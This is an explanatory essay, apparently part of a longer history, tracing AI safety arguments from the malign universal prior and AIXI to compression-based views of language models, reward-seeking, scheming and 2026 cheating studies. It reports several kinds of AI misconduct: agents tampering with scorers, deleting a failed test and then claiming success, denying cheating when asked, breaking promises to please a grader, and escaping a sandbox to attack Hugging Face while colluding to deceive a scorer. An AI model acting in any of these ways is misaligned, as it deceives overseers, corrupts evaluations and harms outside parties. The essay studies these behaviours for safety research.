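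Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the fullest version of Christiano's argument. It begins by claiming that very short programs contain universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose rules fit into about 4 bytes in the most compact language. Xu allowed 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads the output from one cell. The 8 bytes are a guess, because nobody has found such a pattern, and Xu thought 10 to 1,000 bytes was a reasonable range for the total. Intelligent life would also have to appear fairly early, because specifying a late moment can take many bits, although some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

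The inhabitants of such a universe might work out that their physics is a short program, and that people elsewhere who consult a universal prior therefore give it weight. If they cared about those other universes, they would have a reason to influence the predictions. One objection is that simulating other universes would be a peculiar use of computing power that they could use for things they value at home. Christiano thinks a tiny fraction of a very large civilisation's resources would be enough. They could even decide by lottery, with a 1 per cent chance of trying, which would reduce their weight by only about 7 bits.

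The beings living inside a computer program would then have to know what data the predictor's users had already seen, because Solomonoff induction discards any program that gets that data wrong. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that these beings can't compute the universal prior, because no program can. They may not need to compute it exactly. In Christiano's later retelling, they spend billions of years simulating other civilisations to find out who uses such priors and for which decisions. But an approximate history isn't enough to match someone's sensor data bit for bit, and Xu accepted that needing very precise historical detail would make their task harder.

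The next difficulty for the inhabitants is controlling the program's output, which might come from a particular cell or a particular kind of event, because they can't see which. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic imagined 80 unknown instructions with three possibilities each, which gives 3^80 combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Christiano replied that the inhabitants could control many possible outputs at once, and that the honest program has the same difficulty, since it needs a rule that picks out one camera on Earth. A rule that reads off the most energetic events in the universe may well be simpler, and an advanced civilisation could control those events. This is a good answer, because only the comparison with the honest program matters, but neither side could calculate the lengths of the two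 programs.

The argument also depends on the inhabitants' program outweighing the honest one. Xu thought the inhabitants could ignore universes that use an unfavourable reference machine, leaving perhaps one in a million or one in a billion, and focus on the one decision in a thousand that is important. Together these advantages are worth 30 to 40 bits. Some critics objected that a program that predicts correctly and then turns treacherous must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu replied that the program specifies only simple physics, and the treachery follows from the inhabitants' plans. Others expected civilisations with opposing aims to cancel out, but they might not if the simplest universe whose inhabitants care about a given decision has far more weight than its rivals.

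Solomonoff's convergence theorem offers little protection here, because it doesn't limit when the errors come. A hostile program could predict perfectly for years and make its one false prediction when the sealed room's answer matters most. The data would count against the program only afterward, which wouldn't help anyone who had already acted on the prediction.

Cole Wyeth had long rejected the malign prior argument. He reasoned that if the ideal predictor thinks we may be living in someone's simulation, perhaps we should think so too, in which case nobody is attacking anything. In April 2025, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth partly accepted it because of the embedding problem. Solomonoff induction doesn't build in the fact, known to people, that anything predicting our universe must be a machine or a brain inside it. It allows for data coming from the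 inside of a star, so it needs extra bits to specify that the data comes from a robot's sensors. Much of that information is already included in the hypothesis of another universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers. The argument then depends on whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe the other universe, which nobody knows.

Wyeth compared the reasoning to the idea that you must have a creator because you are a thinking being and not a rock. He guessed that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, because the hostile universe would have to be simple, produce life early, have vast computing power and contain inhabitants who care about strangers they will never meet. He also expected the hostile universe's influence to fade as important moments passed without any interference. That seems the most reasonable verdict on the ideal predictor, which nobody can run.

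### From the universal prior to trained models

A practical predictor would have to limit its programs' length and running time. One commenter on Wyeth's post thought such a predictor would still behave sensibly, because a version of the usual error bound applies to it. Another replied that the time limit would usually rule out programs that simulate our universe, and that the search might instead find a compact program that is itself a good general predictor and has its own goals. That program could predict accurately until a false prediction would serve its goals. The second commenter offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the error bound would rule this out.

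This version could apply to machine learning, and it doesn't require a distant civilisation. Training adjusts a neural network until it fits the data, but many different networks would fit equally well. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, which plays the role of the prior in Solomonoff's theory. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argued that neural networks in effect use the wrong prior and so generalise in ways people wouldn't endorse. He considered this a problem for safety as well as for performance.

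*How likely are malign priors over objectives* discusses the same gap in terms of motives. Two models can behave identically throughout training, one because it has the goals its designers intended and the other because behaving well serves some different goal. More training data of the same kind can't distinguish them, so the outcome depends on inductive bias, which researchers understand poorly. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page, which collects posts on Christiano's idea, includes one on whether the smallest circuit able to do a task could be deceptive.

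This worry also had a source outside the universal prior. In 2003, Yudkowsky described to Goertzel a selfish AI that also behaved well while it was weak, but its programmer had made it selfish on purpose because of a mistaken theory of morality. Christiano suggested that a search that rewards only accurate prediction might select a program with a goal even if nobody wrote one in.

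## Language models and the second look at the early debate, 2018 to 2026

From 2018, companies ran searches of this kind on a very large scale. That year OpenAI trained a neural network called GPT to predict the next word in thousands of books, and with a little extra training it did well on tests of reading and reasoning. In 2019 GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without this extra training, and in 2020 GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples. Training adjusted each network's parameters to make the text more probable, which is the same as making its compressed form shorter.

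Mahoney had argued in 1999 that a machine with the right probabilities for text could answer a question by working out which answer was likely to come next. GPT-3 answered questions this way, though it had learned from hundreds of gigabytes of text, while the Hutter Prize gave its entrants one gigabyte. By 2023 well-known researchers were explaining the new models with the older idea of compression. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) mentions Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who used it to explain why networks learn so much from unlabelled data.

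### Language models as compressors

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that included Hutter, measured how well these models compress data. They connected several models to an arithmetic coder and tested them on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The largest model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and learned mainly from text. The table gives compressed sizes as a percentage of the original size.

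| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla also beat PNG, an image format that compressed the images to 58.5 per cent of their original size, and FLAC, an audio format that compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. The paper's abstract gives even smaller sizes for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech.

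The images and speech are a more interesting test than the text. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it probably contained much of the text, but it is unlikely to have contained much image or sound data. The model's parameters stayed fixed and it received the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes, so it had to infer the patterns in each piece from that piece's earlier bytes. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images.

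The last column shows the result under the contest's rules, which count the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, or 140 times the size of the file. The 2024 Hutter Prize record is about 11.1 per cent of the original size, and Chinchilla's compressed text is smaller than that by 2.8 per cent of the original. At those rates, Chinchilla would have to compress about 5 TB before the space saved equalled the size of the model. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller networks, where each amount of data has a best model size and a larger model increases the total size.

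In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether better compressors are also more capable. They compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area, they collected roughly 100 million characters of web pages, Python code or mathematics papers, choosing recent material to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They calculated how many bits per character each model needed to encode the text, giving every model the same length of preceding text to use.

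Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of −0.93 between the overall averages. A model's bits per character predicted its average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The relationship held across models of different designs from different companies. A few million characters of text were enough to measure it.

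But the correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the skill, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because these seemed to have been trained on benchmark questions. And a correlation can't show that compression produces ability, since a developer who spends more on training usually improves both.

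*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested programming models on a new collection of code and found a logarithmic relationship between compression and scores. Going from 0.8 bits per character to 0.4 raises the score as much as going from 0.4 to 0.2. A short stretch of this curve looks almost straight, so the result may be compatible with the earlier linear finding. *Know Your Limits* (2025) calls large language models by far the most effective compressors of language, and looks for designs that would compress as well with less training.

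*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a 2026 paper, disputes work that treats the models as approximations of Solomonoff's method. A trained network on its own is lossy, because nobody can recover all its training text from its parameters. Adding an arithmetic coder makes it lossless, since the coder stores whatever the network fails to predict. But lossless compression doesn't make a network a Solomonoff predictor, which would have to consider every program that fits the data.

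Gwern judged that the Hutter Prize had hardly influenced mainstream AI. But at least one paper, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), names the prize as its original inspiration. It approaches a set of visual puzzles by using a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor, without first training the network on a large body of data.

### What these results support

The benchmark results are good evidence that compression can measure what a predictor knows. Before 2018 this claim rested on theory and file sizes, and nobody had shown that better compression went with better answers. Hutter had gone further in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying "I don't see any difference between compression, understanding and prediction." The results fit that view but can't establish it, because a test score is only a rough sign of understanding.

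They do not support compression as a goal. Hutter himself separated prediction from action. In the same interview, he described science as compression but treated the choice of experiments as part of decision-making.

The results also cover only part of how companies build a current model. Huang and colleagues tested models trained only to predict text, because further training specialises a model in answering requests, and it is then no longer a general compressor. Most people use models that have had this further training, which now includes a large amount of reinforcement learning. In this reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at programming and other tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

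Developers therefore now use both parts of Hutter's design, a predictor and a reward, but combine them differently. AIXI's planner uses its predictor without altering it, while reinforcement learning changes the network that makes the predictions. Much of the renewed safety debate is about the effects of that change.

### Is a text predictor a safe imitator?

In an April 2023 post, "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators", Yudkowsky argued that a network trained only to continue human writing shouldn't be expected to resemble the people who wrote it, because predicting text is often harder than writing it. For example, a web page may show a hash, a scrambled fingerprint of a piece of text, followed by the text itself. The writer started with the text and computed the hash in an instant. A model that sees the hash first would have to run the calculation backwards, which is practically impossible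 if the hash is a good one. A scientist can also write down the result of an experiment after seeing it, while a perfect predictor would need to work it out in advance. Yudkowsky concluded that human ability is not the upper limit of what the training task demands.

Jan Kulveit, another safety researcher, agreed with that conclusion but thought people were in much the same position. On one common account, brains constantly predict sensory input, and the world is far too complicated for any brain to do this perfectly. We can't tell how well a learner will do at a training task from how hard the task is.

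*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows how a computer could efficiently predict sequences in Solomonoff's manner if a fast program could estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a set time. But a fast program that could estimate this for every string could also distinguish a cipher's output from noise, because the cipher's output has a short description and noise almost never does. If modern ciphers are secure, no such program exists, and computers will remain unable to do parts of Yudkowsky's ideal task.

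Yudkowsky was right that learning to imitate people doesn't limit a model to their level of ability. This alone doesn't make a predictor dangerous, but a model that predicts people well can also continue a dangerous person's writing. Developers have also trained most deployed models with rewards, so the question of whether a pure predictor is dangerous no longer applies to them directly.

### Did AIXI mislead people about reward?

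AIXI chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. In a July 2022 post, "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner argued that people had wrongly carried this picture over to neural networks. In a common kind of reinforcement learning, the reward is only a number in the training rule:

```
change in parameters = learning rate × reward × ∇ log(probability of the action taken)
```

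The symbol ∇ denotes the direction that would make the action more likely. A large reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action, even if that computation involved no thought of reward. A robot rewarded for collecting rubbish may come to want tidy rooms, or to like picking things up.

This rule also doesn't strengthen an action that the network never tries. Suppose a network would tamper with its reward in one attempt out of a billion, and training lasts a million attempts. The chance that it ever tampers is only about one in a thousand, so training will almost certainly never reinforce tampering, however large the reward for it. AIXI, by contrast, would choose to tamper as soon as it predicted that reward.

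Critics had two good replies. Some practical agents do plan with a learned estimate of reward, as AIXI does. And a network trained on thousands of different tasks may learn one strategy that helps with all of them, which is to work out what the grader wants. Such a network could tamper in a new situation without having practised that particular form of tampering. Ajeya Cotra made an argument of this kind the same month.

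*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues in Hutter's own group, showed that an agent can replace planning with learning and, under certain assumptions, still approach AIXI's expected reward. The agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions and looks for the best choice only one step ahead. Its predictions about itself improve as it learns from those choices. In experiments with computable versions, it beat the planning agent in three environments and matched it in two. The result doesn't refute Turner's point that a trained network might have no explicit estimate of reward, because Self-AIXI still has one and picks the action that scores highest.

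An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence. The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping an explicit promise.

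| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preferences changed the early version's behaviour by 16 points and the late version's by 78. Across 14 programming evaluations, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while the influence of other authorities changed relatively little. The design is clever because it can distinguish a model aimed at helping from one aimed at a high score, even though the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping.

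The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This may be because Olmo had too little reinforcement learning, or a different kind. Turner's post holds up well as an explanation of why reward-seeking isn't automatic, but it is a much weaker reason to expect reward-seeking to be rare. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning.

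### Knowing human values and caring about them

Yudkowsky had argued that human values are too complex for a short rule to capture. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett asked on LessWrong whether GPT-4 had undercut this argument. Its judgments about everyday situations were about as sensible as most people's, including that someone who asks for a full cauldron doesn't want a flooded workshop. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had considered it hard to obtain a usable function that rates outcomes as people would, and that developers now had something close to one. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that advanced AI would fail to understand people.

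Yudkowsky answered that Barnett had misread the argument. He said MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, which is a different task from getting them into its model of the world.

His earlier writing mostly supports him. In 2006 he told Hibbard that an AI doesn't check its program against what the programmers meant, and in 2011 he recommended that an AI learn human values in detail. But in the argument, the complexity of values mattered mainly because it made them hard to specify, and here Barnett has a point. The question "What would a decent person think of this plan?" is a short way to refer to a very long description of human values. Hutter gave a similar example in a 2020 interview. A short program can print a library of every possible book, but picking out the interesting ones takes a lot of information. A language model has already acquired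 much of that information from human writing, so the programmer no longer has to supply it.

A function that works in conversation may still fail as a goal. Suppose the model misjudges one plan in a million, and a powerful AI searches a billion plans for the one the model rates highest. The model will misjudge about a thousand plans, and the search will tend to pick one that the model badly overrates. Wei Dai raised a similar objection in 2002, arguing that a clever agent will exploit a weaker judge.

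The o3 experiment also supports Yudkowsky's distinction. The late version sometimes wrote in its reasoning that finishing the task conflicted with what its developers wanted, and broke its promise anyway, so ignorance of their wishes does not explain those cases. Barnett's argument still holds for one part of the problem, which turned out to be easier than much early writing implied.

### Does simplicity predict scheming?

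A scheming model behaves well during training to gain power later. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took seriously a counting argument for expecting such models. The argument is that very many goals would give a model a reason to scheme and only a few are the goals its developers intend, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this in February 2024, pointing out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns from some labelled pictures and must then label 100 new ones as cats or dogs. There are 2^100 ways to label the new pictures and only one is entirely right, so by counting alone, we would expect the network to do no better than chance. Real networks do far better, which means that training doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit the training pictures.

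Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were counting the wrong things. He would count programs, weighted as in the universal prior, where each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Under that weighting, the simple rule about cats and dogs outweighs the many complicated ones, and the argument no longer implies that networks fail to generalise.

The reply restores counting as a valid method, but the conclusion then depends on program lengths that nobody knows. Suppose, using invented figures, that the intended goal takes 1,000 bits to write, while a schemer needs 50 bits for some simple goal and 200 for the reasoning that makes it behave well. The schemer is then 750 bits shorter and has 2^750 times the weight. But if the network already understands what its developers want, a 20-bit pointer might be enough to specify the goal, and the honest model would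 have 2^230 times the schemer's weight. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what a model has already learned, which is the question Barnett raised.

Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network has a separate place for its goal, which training fills with the simplest goal that works. If there is no such place, we learn little about networks by comparing the lengths of goals. Overall, they were right that the argument gives no good estimate of how likely scheming is, although it does help explain why good behaviour in training can't rule scheming out. The o3 results don't settle the matter either, because Højmark and colleagues measured whether a model follows the grader, which doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

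### Cheating in 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

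| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, for example), so small differences in rank mean little. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

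Harder tasks seem to lead to more cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 such tasks and found that 37.1 per cent of their successes involved cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. Strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when told not to.

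Rates are lower in everyday use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents severely misreported their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

This cheating only partly resembles reward seizure. AIXI receives a reward in every cycle, and the worry was that it would take control of that signal and then guard it. A model taking one of these tests generally receives no training reward, because its developers aren't updating it, so it has no live signal to seize. An agent that tampers with a scorer is more like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which fakes the observation that it has succeeded. Other kinds of cheating have little to do with either. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage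 space deleted a file another team was still using, which was reckless but didn't fool a scoring system.

The closest case to the old prediction came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) says they were looking for answers to the test. Faisal adds that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

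Training is unlikely to have rewarded the agents for breaking into Hugging Face. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, therefore attributes the attack to reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score well and acts on it. This differs from reward hacking, which is unintended behaviour that scores well, and a model can do either without the other. A simple game-playing program that drives a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. Meinke's explanation is plausible, and it fits the critics' reply to Turner. But the agents were pursuing a good result on one test, and the incident is not evidence for the early theory's more alarming claim that a machine would go on to defend its false reward against people.

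The pattern across models doesn't fit a simple reading of the theory either. On that reading, a better predictor should discover the delusion box sooner, yet Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently reduce cheating, but it is harder to tell why a model refrains from it. Meinke describes a model that considers faking its test results, decides that a grader would probably notice, and does the work properly. A low cheating score doesn't show whether a model is like this one or has no inclination to cheat. Yudkowsky's selfish but obedient AI raised the same difficulty in 2003.

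Researchers have also trained reward-seeking models on purpose. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes one that Anthropic made to find out how badly it would behave. Such an experiment can show where reward-seeking might lead, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

### The participants' later views

Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic, and his argument has moved away from AIXI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that developers grow modern AIs without understanding them, and that training gives a machine drives its makers did not choose and cannot predict. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners. Turner starts from a similar premise, that a machine need not come to pursue what its training rewards.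 He found this encouraging, while Yudkowsky and Soares think almost any unintended drive would be fatal in a sufficiently powerful machine.

Goertzel published a critical response to the book that year. He still thought, much as he had on the AGI list in 2003, that the way people build and raise an AI would shape its values. His argument is stronger now because language models absorb a great deal about human values from human culture, but the o3 experiment suggests that later training can override what they absorb.

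Legg told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that a safe system would need a good model of the world, a good understanding of human ethics, and reliable reasoning to apply that understanding to its decisions. Like Barnett, he proposed using what models know about values, but he also wanted people to check the system's reasoning. His warning in September 2026 that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety is consistent with his thesis.

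Hutter has mostly continued his own work on AIXI as part of the world, and Schmidhuber his work on compression progress.
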